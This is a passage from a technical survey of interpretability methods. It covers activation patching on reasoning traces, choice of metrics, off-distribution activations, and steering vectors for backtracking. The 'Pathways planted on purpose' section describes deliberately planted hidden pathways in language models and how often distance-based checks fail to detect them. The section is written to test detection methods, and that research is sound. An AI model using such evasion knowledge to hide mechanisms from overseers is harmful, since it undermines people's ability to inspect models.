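With zeros, the "5" looks more important, because the gap falls by 5 points there and by 4 at the "6". With the donors, the "6" looks far more important, because the gap falls by 9 points there and by 4 at the "5". The effect found with zeros is real, since the model does depend on the position of the "5". But a researcher who concludes from it that the model relies on the written sum has a false positive.

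### Finding a donor for a trace

The two pen traces match token for token, which real traces seldom do. A run without reasoning has no positions that correspond to the step's, and this caused much of the trouble in the StrategyQA audit. Dura and colleagues and Mehrafarin and colleagues avoid the problem by moving activations in the other direction, from the trace to the position where a direct-answer run is about to give its answer. Every run has such a position. But the direct-answer run never contained the step, so the test shows whether the activation can help produce an answer, not whether the model used the step in its own trace.

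Two traces with reasoning can also differ in length and wording. If one run writes "3 × 2 = 6" and the other writes "He buys 6 pens", copying activations position by position puts those for "buys" where those for "×" were. To avoid this, a researcher can write the donor trace by copying the receiver's text and changing the number and everything that depends on it, then run the model over the result. The positions then line up, as long as the old and new numbers have the same number of tokens. But the model might have phrased the donor trace differently, so its activations may partly reflect the unexpected wording. Li and Janson note that some tasks don't allow well-matched pairs.

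Dura and colleagues object to such edits for a different reason. They worry that changing numbers or operators inside a trace may disturb the reasoning process as well as its content, so they use a direct-answer run as the contrast. The concern is fair, but a run with no reasoning differs from the original in many more ways than a run with one changed number.

Even when the content matches, a patched activation can carry information about its old position. GPT-2 adds a vector for each token's position before the first layer, so an activation from token 40 still carries information about position 40 when a researcher moves it to token 25. Llama and Qwen models instead rotate queries and keys inside the attention layers. A patch to the residual stream therefore gets a new key that fits its new position, but a patch that copies stored keys directly may bring the old position along. Even in the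 residual stream, an activation may indirectly encode how far the solution has progressed. Researchers can check for these effects by adding a neutral sentence early in the donor problem, which shifts the step without changing its content. If patching in the shifted "6" changes the answer, the test is measuring the effect of position as well as arithmetic.

A donor from an unrelated question changes the most at once. An activation from "5 × 8 = 40" in a bus problem differs in its number, its topic and perhaps its place in the solution, so if the answer changes, it is hard to say why. Closer donors can separate these factors. "3 boxes of 2 eggs" changes the topic but keeps the calculation, and "3 pens and then 3 more" changes the operation but still gives 6. If either changes the answer, the model uses more than just the number from that position.

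### Donors from the same question, another question and random numbers

Dura and colleagues compared three donors. Their direct-answer prompt contains one example question with a bare answer, and their reasoning prompt has one with a worked solution. Both prompts lead the model to finish with "The answer is". For each token in the trace, they took the output of one attention head at a time and put it into the direct-answer run just after that phrase. They grouped the tokens by part of speech and kept the three heads in each group whose patches worked best. They then patched all of these heads together, because single heads barely changed the output.

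The measure of success was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the next-token probabilities of the patched run and those of the reasoning run, which is 0 if the two are identical and at most about 0.693. Without a patch, the average was 0.3865. Patching in activations from the same question's trace lowered it to 0.2415, and activations from another question's trace lowered it to 0.2594. Random vectors did not reproduce the improvement.

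The same-question donor has a trace, which the receiver lacks, and a different example in its prompt. Its effect may therefore include the solution to the problem, the habit of working in steps and some influence from the example. The donor from another question cannot contain this problem's solution, so any effect it has must come from something more general, such as a tendency to give a number after some working. The random donor contains neither the solution nor this general information, so it tests only the effect of disturbing the model.

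The other question's numbers are wrong for this problem and may push the output away from the right answer. If they do, subtracting the second donor's effect from the first's gives the benefit of the right numbers plus the harm of the wrong ones, so the difference cannot be attributed to the solution alone.

A bigger flaw is that, for each of the 32 problems, they chose the heads that did best on that problem and then reported the result on the same problem, using the same measure. The model has 336 heads, and the selection runs separately for each part of speech, so some heads will look good by luck, and testing them on the same problem keeps that luck in the result. Using a donor from another question has the same flaw, because the procedure picks the heads from that question's trace that best move the *current* problem's output in the desired direction. The random control also includes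 a selection step, but it tries only one random vector per head, so it has fewer chances to do well by luck.

Choosing heads on half the problems and testing them on the other half would settle this. Some of the effect would probably remain, because the same heads keep coming up across problems. The real donors led to only 89 to 99 different heads across all 32 problems, while the random vectors led to 175 to 186. But the averages come from very few problems, and individual results vary widely. On one multiplication problem, the same-question donor left a divergence of 0.5896, while a donor from another question left only 0.1784.

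### What a successful transplant shows

For almost every problem, Mehrafarin and colleagues found at least one patch that worked, but many patches seemed to restart the model's reasoning rather than transfer a result. The model could write up to 400 tokens after each patch, which left plenty of room for new reasoning, and the more detailed results support this interpretation.

Activations from the first quarter of the trace worked 33.6% of the time in the Llama model, compared with 22.0% for the last quarter. If the patches transferred results, the last quarter should have worked better, because the model has written few results by the end of the first. When the model had plenty of tokens to write with, a single location in the first quarter, at the same relative position and layer in every problem, was enough to solve 71% to 80% of the problems. The best location in any other quarter solved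 no more than 24%. The last quarter did best only when the model had fewer than 25 tokens, and then only after a search over at least 50 locations.

The model's responses after the patch also suggest that the activations did not contain finished answers. The model was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote out full reasoning, but only 10.8% of the time when it gave just a final answer, which is little better than the 8.7% it achieved without any patch. These averages weight the problems differently, so the comparison is rough, but finished answers should have made the short responses much more accurate.

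An activation is sufficient here if it can lead to a right answer when the model also has the question and enough room to write. An instruction to reason step by step is also sufficient in this sense, since it raised the Llama model's accuracy from 8.7% to 84.6%. Some of the patches may do little more than get the model to reason step by step, as the instruction does.

The control with random vectors does not rule out that the patched activation only switches the model into step-by-step reasoning. Mehrafarin and colleagues took about 65,000 successful patches and rotated each activation away from its original direction while keeping its length. At a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the original, 67.0% of the patches still worked, and at 0.25, 33.3% did. So the direction matters, and disturbance alone does not explain most of the successes. But an activation that only triggered this switch would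 also have a particular direction. An activation from another problem's trace would be a more informative control. If it worked equally well, the patch would have transferred a way of responding rather than a solution. Dura and colleagues' result with such activations makes this plausible, although their model was much smaller and they patched only selected heads.

### How to measure the change

A patch changes the probabilities of all possible next tokens, and each metric looks at a different part of that change. The log-probability of the original answer $r$ depends on its own logit and on all the others:

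$$\log p(r) = z(r) - \log \sum_t e^{z(t)}$$

A rise in any other token's logit lowers the probability of 11. In the table above, zeros at the "5" and a donor at the "6" both leave 11 with a probability of 5%, although the zeros lead the model to answer 10 and the donor leads it to the predicted 13. The logit difference, $z(11) - z(13)$, distinguishes the two cases, since it is 1 with the zeros and −3 with the donor. But it ignores every other token, so the value of 1 doesn't show that 10 has overtaken both 11 and 13.

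Divergences such as KL and Jensen–Shannon measure changes across the whole distribution, so they are useful when nobody knows in advance what a patch will do. However, they also pick up changes unrelated to the answer. If a patch makes the model write "eleven" instead of "11", the divergence is large even though the answer is the same. Checking only whether the answer flips avoids this problem but misses any effect too small to change the answer.

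Raw probability was once a common choice of metric, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* shows how much it can affect a conclusion. Earlier work had suggested that models retrieve a fact about a subject at the last token of the subject's name. The paper compared metrics by patching MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL on short factual prompts without reasoning traces. The last subject token appeared much more important under probability than under the logit difference. When the corrupted prompts had a different subject, the ratio the paper reports for that token was 4.33 under probability and 1.22 under the logit difference. When the corruption was random noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77.

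Heimersheim and Nanda explain the discrepancy. Most patching effects add up in logits, but probability is exponential in logits, so measuring probability exaggerates effects near a threshold and hides the rest. With two possible answers, reducing the favourite's logit lead from 6 to 4 lowers its probability by 1.6 percentage points. Reducing the lead from 1 to −1 is the same change in logits, but it lowers the probability by 46 points.

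They recommend log-probability as well as the logit difference, because both are roughly linear in logits. But log-probability loses this linearity when the model is nearly certain. Reducing the logit difference from 6 to 4 lowers the log-probability by only 0.016, whereas reducing it from −4 to −6 lowers the log-probability by almost 2. Models are often nearly certain of the answer by the end of a trace, so log-probability can produce a false null where researchers want to test reasoning. The CoT Mediation Index has the same weakness because it is built on log-probabilities.

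Dura and colleagues provide a case from actual reasoning. Besides the divergence, they measured the margin $M$, the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit of any other token, and how much of the difference between the two runs a patch recovers:

$$\mathrm{MRR} = \frac{M_{\text{patch}} - M_{\text{direct}}}{M_{\text{reasoning}} - M_{\text{direct}}}$$

The average was 0.1780 with the same-question donor and 0.0962 with a donor from another question. The donor from another question is therefore 54% as effective by this measure, but 88% as effective by the reduction in divergence. The transferred content looks about half specific to the problem by the first metric and mostly general by the second.

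Part of the reason may be that a patch can improve its divergence score through any resemblance to the reasoning run, including its format and its errors, and that run was wrong on 11 of the 32 problems. The comparison is imperfect because they selected the heads separately for each metric. In the same-question condition, the two sets shared an average of 56.4% of their combined heads. Both metrics also cover only the first token of the answer. Qwen2.5 models write numbers one digit at a time, so a patch that produced 17 instead of 11 could score as well as one that produced 11.

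The patch effect that Mehrafarin and colleagues report divides the fall in the original answer's probability by the probability that remains, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.05 gives 17. In their experiment, the original answer is the one the model gives without reasoning, which is usually wrong. A high value means that the model has moved away from that answer, but not necessarily towards the right one.

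Heimersheim and Nanda advise using several metrics, at least one of them continuous. For a single reasoning step, flip-to-target works well alongside the logit difference between the original and the predicted answer, because flip-to-target is a strict test that can miss the weak effects the logit difference detects. Publishing the logits of both answers and of the strongest competitor would also let readers see whether the patch redirected the model or merely damaged it.

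## Activations the model would never produce by itself

Patching often creates a state unlike those in ordinary runs, even though both parts of the patched state come from such runs. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in two dimensions.

Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$, and a researcher patches only the first coordinate. Measured from the centre, the donor activation is $(r, 0)$ and the receiver activation is $(0, r)$, both on the edge of the disc. The patched activation takes its first coordinate from the donor and keeps its second, so it is $(r, r)$. Its distance from the centre is

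$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = \sqrt{2}\,r \approx 1.41r$$

Patching can combine coordinates from two natural activations into an activation the model never produces. If the natural activations cover a disc evenly, only about 9.5% of random pairs give a patched activation outside it. But Grant and colleagues prove that some pairs will always give one outside the natural region unless every value of each coordinate can occur with every value of the others. Among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the axes meet this condition.

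A patch to a reasoning step usually replaces the whole residual stream at a position, so the inserted vector is natural by itself. The proof still applies if we treat the activations at all positions as one long vector. In the pen problem, patching in the "8" changes that long vector at only one position, and the rest still comes from a question with 3 packs. An ordinary run would hardly ever produce that "8" alongside those other activations.

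Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common methods move activations. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations of two classes. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rebuilds an activation from a few learned features, and researchers often put the rebuilt activation back into the model. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, uses gradient descent to find directions in activation space where swapping values between two runs changes the answer as predicted. They tested the first two methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of DAS on a 7-billion-parameter model. They used the Earth Mover's Distance, which is roughly the least movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. All three methods produced activations that were further from the natural ones than a matching set of natural activations was. Grant and colleagues stress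 that this doesn't make the methods invalid, because some divergence is harmless.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Divergence is harmless if nothing downstream responds to it. Suppose the next computation multiplies the activation $h$ by a weight matrix $W$. The null space of $W$ contains every vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$, so adding such a vector makes no difference:

$$W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh$$

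Grant and colleagues extend this idea to everything the model computes after the patch. A change is in the behavioural null space if it leaves the final output the same for every activation in a chosen set. For example, if later layers respond only to whether some quantity is positive, a patch can move it from 0.3 to 0.9 without changing the output, even if 0.9 never occurs naturally alongside the rest of the activation. Whether this is harmless depends on the claim, because the same change could mislead someone studying a layer between the patch and the output.

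Pernicious divergence yields its result through computation that natural runs do not use. Grant and colleagues build a small network to show how this happens. It receives four numbers and has three units:

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5)$$
$$u_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The network answers A if the three units sum to more than zero, and B otherwise. A has two natural activations, $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, and so does B, $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$. Mean-difference patching adds $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$ to each B activation.

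| Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the answer to A, so the answers alone don't show that the patches work differently. The first works entirely through $u_3$, which is inactive for every natural activation, so it reveals nothing about how the network normally arrives at A. The second works through $u_1$, as one of the natural A activations does. Only the first patch fits the explanation given by Grant and colleagues, who attribute the success of mean-difference patching here to the inactive unit.

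A patch can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues give the network a third answer, C, which depends on a signal from the context. Normally the network answers C only if the signal exceeds 1.25, but the first patch above lowers this threshold to 0.75. At a signal of 0.5, the patch seems to do just what the researcher wanted, but at 1 it makes the network answer C. This is especially concerning for reasoning traces, because the context changes with every token the model writes.

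### A dormant pathway and a dispute about it

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how a search for a meaningful direction can end up with one that natural runs don't use. Patching along a direction $v$ of length one copies only the donor's value along $v$ into the receiver:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{receiver}} + \big(v \cdot h_{\text{donor}} - v \cdot h_{\text{receiver}}\big)\,v$$

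For this to change the answer, the two runs must differ along $v$, and changes along $v$ must be able to affect the output. Two unrelated directions can supply these properties. A disconnected direction differs between the runs, but nothing downstream reads it. A dormant direction could affect the output, but it has the same value in both runs. Makelov and colleagues combine them:

$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\big(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}}\big)$$

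If the runs differ by $\Delta$ along the disconnected direction, the patch adds $\Delta/2$ along each of the two directions. It therefore turns half of a difference that had no effect into a change along a direction that affects the output.

Their toy network turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second value plus the third, so its output equals $x$. Patching from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, changes the hidden values from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch produces the output for input 5 without changing the third value, the only one that affects the output in natural runs. Patching all three values also gives 5, but the dormant second value then stays at 0.

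Makelov and colleagues report the same phenomenon in GPT-2 small, on two-name sentences like those Li and Janson used. Using DAS, they found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They expect such directions to be common in MLP layers. They also found a direction in the residual stream that further experiments supported, and they do not reject patching along directions altogether.

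*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects to both the test and the data. The test removes the part of $v$ that lies in the null space of the next weights, and labels $v$ an illusion if patching along the remainder has much less effect than patching along $v$. Wu and colleagues apply this to the third hidden value in the toy network, whose direction is $(0,0,1)$ and which both sides accept as genuine. The remainder is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching along it gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test wrongly labels the direction an illusion.

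That calculation depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length of about 0.45. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that the original code rescales the remainder to length one and that this makes the failure worse. But putting the rescaled direction into the patching formula gives exactly 5, so the genuine direction passes. The illusory direction passes too, because the network's output depends on only one direction in the hidden values. We therefore can't use the toy network to check whether the rescaled test works.

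Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the data. In the MLP layers of GPT-2, patching along the learned directions changed the answer to the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, whereas GPT-2 solves 91.6% of the problems by itself. Makelov and colleagues had relied on a shift in the logit difference. Wu and colleagues think a 4% success rate means the method failed to find any relevant structure, and they would consider a well-supported case an interesting discovery about the network rather than an illusion.

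The toy network still proves that a patch can succeed along a direction that natural runs don't use. The reply casts doubt on how often this happens in real models. The construction also requires the researcher to choose a direction. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane replaced the whole residual stream at a step, so they had no way to separate a disconnected direction from a dormant one at that position. A researcher who searches a step's activation for "the direction that encodes the product" does face this risk.

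### Pathways planted on purpose

The dispute is hard to settle in an ordinary model because nobody knows which successful patches worked through the wrong mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) avoid this problem by planting the wrong mechanisms themselves. They ran 1,405,500 interventions on GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, across 928 configurations of model, task, layer and pathway.

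Both main tasks use short prompts with two possible next words. In the gender task, the model completes sentences like "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". In the agreement task, it completes phrases like "The keys near the cabinet" with "is" or "are". An intervention succeeds if it makes the model give the word that fits the donor prompt a higher probability than the other word.

Each planted unit computes

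$$a(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot x - b)$$

where $x$ is the input to a later MLP layer and $u$ is a fixed direction. Liu and Chen set $b$ slightly above the highest value of $u \cdot x$ on any benchmark prompt, so the unit is always silent in natural runs. An intervention can push $u \cdot x$ past the threshold, and then the unit influences the answer. By rerunning each intervention with the planted units switched off, they can tell exactly which successes depended on them.

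The pathways come in four kinds. Silent pathways are new units that push directly on the output. Hijack pathways add a strong signal to one existing neuron, and distributed pathways spread it over 64. All three are visible, meaning that some unit goes outside its natural range. In-range pathways spread the signal over 128 neurons and clip each neuron's activation to its natural range, so only the combination of activations is unnatural.

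If off-distribution activations cause the trouble, the obvious check is to measure how far a patched activation is from natural ones. Liu and Chen scored such checks by AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen success through a planted pathway gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine success. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. One check used the distance to the nearest natural activation. Another used the local-PCA distance, which is the distance to a flat surface fitted through the 30 nearest natural activations. On the gender task, both scored between 0.21 and 0.46, depending on the model and the kind of pathway, and neither exceeded 0.62 on any task.

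Scores below 0.5 mean that false successes were usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while a genuine success often takes a larger one. This may depend on how they built the pathways, since the units switch on just beyond the natural range and then have a strong effect. Naturally occurring pathways might be harder to activate. Reversing the measure wouldn't make it reliable, because it was close to chance on the agreement task in the two Pythia models.

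The distances worked better when failed interventions were included with the successes, with local-PCA distance scoring between 0.53 and 0.84. They give some indication of which interventions have strayed, but they are of little use among successes, from which researchers mostly draw their conclusions. Grant and colleagues' own check did not fix this. It isolates the unnatural part of a patched activation, adds it to natural activations and measures how much the output changes. Among successes, its scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

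### Testing the computation after the patch

Liu and Chen's alternative examines what happens downstream. Let $LD$ be the logit difference between the two answers after an intervention. They collect natural prompts that lead to the same answer and record the range of each later MLP neuron at the final position, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at either end. Then they repeat the intervention while forcing every neuron to stay within its range. If $LD_\Pi$ is the new logit difference, the Hidden-Pathway Contribution is

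$$\mathrm{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(LD)\,(LD - LD_\Pi)\big)}{\mathrm{median}_x\,|LD(x)|}$$

The denominator is the typical size of the logit difference on natural prompts. Suppose it is 4, and a patch makes the model prefer "she" by 3 logits. If the model prefers "he" by 1 logit after the neurons are restricted to their ranges, the HPC is $(3 + 1)/4 = 1$. The restriction therefore removes as much support for "she" as a natural prompt typically provides. Divergence in the null space does not change any later neuron, so it does not contribute to the score.

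The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among successful interventions across the four models. For the last column, Liu and Chen first project each layer's activations onto a surface fitted to the nearest natural ones, then apply the clamping.

| Task and pathway | Local-PCA distance | HPC | HPC with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, visible | 0.21–0.43 | 0.82–0.94 | 0.82–0.93 |
| Gender, in-range | 0.25–0.46 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.48–0.85 |
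| Agreement, visible | 0.22–0.62 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.87–0.99 |
| Agreement, in-range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.63–0.94 | 0.75–0.90 |

The good results on visible pathways follow partly from the test's design. A silent planted unit has a natural range of zero, so clamping it is almost the same as switching it off, and Liu and Chen determine the right label by switching it off. They describe these cases as a sanity check. In-range pathways are a harder test, which HPC often fails. Projection helps in both Pythia models and on agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, but on the gender task it reaches only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen2.5-7B.

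The scores are also less stable than they appear in the table. For visible pathways in GPT-2 on the gender task, HPC averages 0.83 to 0.87 across configurations, but pooling the interventions from all configurations gives 0.68 to 0.77. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware with the same code, its HPC score fell from 0.86 to 0.76, and successes through planted pathways fell from 246 to 66.

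DAS makes false successes more likely because it searches for whatever changes the answer. When Liu and Chen trained it on models with visible pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes on the gender task relied mostly on those pathways. They also ran a search that excluded the direction DAS had found in the clean model and the 32 directions in which natural activations vary most. This search still succeeded on 8% to 26% of the gender examples, mostly through planted pathways. These results support Makelov and colleagues' warning about searches, at least where a convenient hidden pathway exists.

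To find out whether such pathways exist naturally, Liu and Chen applied HPC to the unmodified models and counted a success as suspicious if its HPC exceeded 1. No successful full patch was suspicious in any model or task, and at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious for mean-difference patching and ordinary DAS. Even the restricted search often produced few or no suspicious successes. In Pythia-6.9B, with the DAS direction and only one main direction of variation excluded, none of its 2,232 successes was suspicious. The true signal probably extends over more directions than the search excluded, as Wu and colleagues' view of distributed information would predict.

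Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With one or four main directions excluded, 30% to 32% of the restricted search's successes on the agreement task were suspicious, as were 12% to 14% on the gender task. All the suspicious successes involved patches at the final token, and none involved normally silent neurons. Without planted pathways, there is no way to confirm that these successes used the wrong mechanism. Clamping can also cause later layers to compensate, which distorts the score.

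As a positive control, Liu and Chen applied the same cut-off to the models with planted pathways. It caught 80% to 94% of the false successes through visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those through in-range pathways. The clean result for full patches is therefore good evidence against pathways that push individual neurons outside their range, but almost no evidence about unnatural combinations.

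### Why a distance threshold needs care

Some tools still flag patched activations by distance. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation $a$ is from the mean $\mu$ while allowing for how much natural activations vary in each direction, as described by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$D = \sqrt{(a - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a - \mu)}$$

In one dimension, $D = 2$ means two standard deviations from the mean, which is fairly unusual. With more dimensions, each one adds 1 to $D^2$ on average, so the average of $D^2$ equals the number of dimensions. An activation with 4,096 dimensions typically has a $D$ of about $\sqrt{4096} = 64$. If the distribution is Gaussian, the standard deviation of $D$ is only about 0.7, so nearly all natural activations have a $D$ between 62 and 66, and almost none are close to the mean.

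*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a library for studying reward models, which score answers during language model training. One of its tools flags any patched activation with $D > 2$. Nadaf gives the threshold "in σ units", but the paper's formula is the one above, with no division by the number of dimensions or its square root. One of the two models Nadaf tests has 4,096 dimensions, so the tool as described would flag practically every natural activation.

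Dividing $D$ by 64 wouldn't make 2 a sensible threshold. A typical activation would then score 1, and it would have to move about 111 standard deviations along a single direction to score 2. Even a change of 10 standard deviations, which is extreme for any one direction, raises the undivided $D$ only from 64 to about 64.8. The tool would also classify a mean ablation as natural, because the mean activation has a distance of zero, even though the model almost never produces activations that close to the mean.

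A better threshold comes from natural activations that weren't used to estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. For the pen problem, these would be activations at the last digit of a product in many similar traces. The researcher could flag patched activations that are farther from $\mu$, or closer to it, than nearly all of these. Estimating $\Sigma$ takes a lot of data, since it has no inverse with fewer than 4,097 samples. Liu and Chen reduced this problem by working mainly in 200 dimensions, but their Mahalanobis scores still ranged from 0.28 to 0.82 among successes.

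For each flagged activation, Nadaf's tool then labels the divergence pernicious if the patch changes the output by at least 10% of the original difference between the two inputs, and harmless otherwise. Because nearly everything is flagged, almost any patch that works would count as pernicious. The rule would be doubtful even with a good threshold, because a large effect may come from the model's normal mechanism.

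### Keeping patches closer to natural activations

Grant and colleagues try to prevent divergence by changing how DAS learns its directions. They find natural activations that already have the properties the patched one should have, and average them to get a target, $h_{CL}$. In the pen problem, the target would be an average over natural traces in which the product is 8 and everything else matches the receiver. They then add a penalty called the counterfactual latent loss, which pulls the patched activation $\hat{h}$ towards this target:

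$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h_{CL} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h_{CL})$$

In the 7-billion-parameter model, small amounts of this penalty reduced divergence without making the patches less accurate. In a small artificial network, using a version of the penalty alone cut the Earth Mover's Distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The directions learned with the penalty worked better on classes they hadn't been trained on.

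Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the loss reduces every kind of divergence and may not remove hidden pathways. Liu and Chen's results are another reason for caution, because their false successes were often closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. The loss can improve a learned direction, but it can't improve a plain copy of the residual stream from a donor run, which has nothing to train.

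Another approach adjusts the activation after the intervention. Liu and Chen mention that Luo and colleagues trained a diffusion model on natural activations and used it to project steered activations back towards the learned distribution. This method also corrects only the patched position, so it can't ensure that later layers behave normally.

Projection can also cause a false null. In Grant and colleagues' three-unit network, projecting either patched activation onto the line between the two natural A activations gives their midpoint, $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$. All three units are zero there, so the network answers B. Grant and colleagues take the loss of the effect as confirmation that divergence had caused it, but projection would remove the effect whatever its cause, because the midpoint doesn't produce A even though it is an average of two A activations. When the patch targets a reasoning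 step, a projection that takes the context into account might undo the patch, because the natural activation that best fits a trace saying "3 × 2 = 6" is one that encodes 6.

Liu and Chen instead tried penalizing unnatural activity in later layers, so far only in GPT-2. With visible pathways on the gender task, the penalty cut the share of DAS successes dominated by planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the overall success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. However, the penalty can steer a search towards the natural mechanism only if the search can reach it. When the search could not use the genuine directions, at least 92% of the remaining successes still relied on the planted pathways.

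### From short prompts to a reasoning step

Liu and Chen's tasks are all short prompts that end in a single choice of word, and none involves a reasoning trace. The geometry also applies to traces, because it concerns vectors rather than text. Distance is probably a weak warning sign there too, since longer text gives no reason to expect activations near the natural ones to be safer. But false successes may occur at different rates in traces.

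The step tests have one advantage over the gender task, where any push in the right direction makes the model output "she" instead of "he". Flip-to-target on the lookup problems of Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane is much stricter, because after a patch at an early step, a hidden pathway is unlikely to produce the predicted name without using some of the normal lookup. The last step lacks most of this protection because the model only has to copy it.

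A patch at layer 8 leaves the lower layers unchanged, so it also creates a conflict between the name in the text and the name in the patched activations. The two agree in an ordinary run, so the model rarely has to resolve such a conflict. If its output follows the patch, it may be using a conflict-resolving mechanism that plays little part in normal reasoning. If its output follows the text, the result may be a false null, because the step could still matter when its text and activations agree.

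HPC would need changes before it could test this. It needs natural runs with the same outcome, which are easy to generate for lookups or pen problems but not for free prose. It also clamps only MLP neurons at the final position, whereas later tokens read a step through attention. Finally, a check at the final answer would miss a hidden pathway, because the pathway needs to act only once, at the first token that differs from the original trace. Suppose the patched "8" leads the model to begin its next step with "8 + 5" instead of "6 + 5". The 8 is then in the text, and the model can reach 13 by ordinary addition.

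## Steering a model while it reasons

Steering usually adds a vector to the model's activations at every token it writes, sometimes for a thousand tokens, so it affects the whole reasoning trace. Researchers mostly use steering to study behaviors that recur throughout a trace, such as expressing doubt about a result or going back over earlier work.

### Building a vector for backtracking

In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues built steering vectors for several such habits in three small models distilled from DeepSeek R1. They collected traces on 500 tasks and had GPT-4o label the parts of each trace. The labels included uncertainty, where the model expresses doubt about its reasoning, and backtracking, where it abandons its approach and tries another.

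The vector for a behaviour at a given layer is a difference of means:

$$u = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{p \in D_+} \bar{a}(p)\; -\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{p \in D} a(p)$$

Here $D_+$ is the set of traces that contain the behaviour and $D$ is the set of all traces. The first term averages the activations over the passages with the right label and over the token just before each passage, where the model may already have committed to the behaviour. The second term is the general average. Venhoff and colleagues then rescale $u$ to the length of the mean activation over all tokens, $\bar{a}_{\text{all}}$:

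$$v = u\,\frac{\lVert \bar{a}_{\text{all}} \rVert}{\lVert u \rVert}$$

Rescaling makes vectors for different behaviours comparable, but it discards the natural size of the difference. If backtracking passages differ from the average by a tenth of the mean activation's length, adding $v$ once shifts the activation by ten times that difference.

They steered at the layer where adding the vector seemed to change the next-token prediction most, excluding early layers where the vector mainly resembled individual tokens. For backtracking, this was layer 12 in the Llama-based model and layer 29 in the larger Qwen-based one. They estimated the change from a gradient and suggested KL divergence as the measure. The printed formula can't be exactly what they ran, because the KL divergence from the unaltered run has a gradient of zero at the unaltered activation.

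On 50 new tasks, adding the vectors made backtracking and uncertainty more frequent, and subtracting them made both less frequent. Venhoff and colleagues do not report a comparison with random vectors of the same length.

A difference of means also picks up anything else that differs on average between the two sets. *The Value Axis* (2026) reports that, among 4,550 traces on competition maths problems, 83% of those with backtracking reached 2,000 tokens, compared with 45% of those without. A "backtracking" vector could therefore also encode problem difficulty or how far the model is into a long trace.

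### How a small push grows

By token 200 of a steered trace, the model's output depends on the steering vector at the current position, the keys and values computed from 199 steered positions, and earlier text that the model might not have written without steering.

Small effects add up quickly when steering stays on throughout a reasoning trace. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of writing "Wait" at the start of each sentence, and steering raises this to 6%. Over 50 sentences, the chance of at least one "Wait" rises from 64% to 95%. After the first one, the model would probably recheck something even if the researcher switched the steering off. Counting every "Wait" in the trace therefore mixes the steering vector's direct effect with the model's ordinary response to its own text.

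The direct effect of steering is easier to isolate at a single token. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) steers only where a model proposes an answer in the middle of its trace, and measures the probability that the next token is a word like "Wait" or "Hmm", before steering has changed any later text. The paper compares a direction for commitment to an answer with one for confidence. The two are nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028, and are effective in different regions of the model. Finding one direction that controls backtracking therefore doesn't show that backtracking depends on that direction alone.

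### Noise that produces "Wait"

Any disturbance to the model might produce some of a steering vector's effect. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, tested this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model made from Llama-3.1-8B. They built their vector at layer 10 from tokens shortly before each backtracking sentence. They measured how many of the model's words were "wait" or "hmm", and compared the vector with five baselines.

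| Added to the activations | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Whether any disturbance has the effect |
| The mean activation | Whether a push towards the average activation has it |
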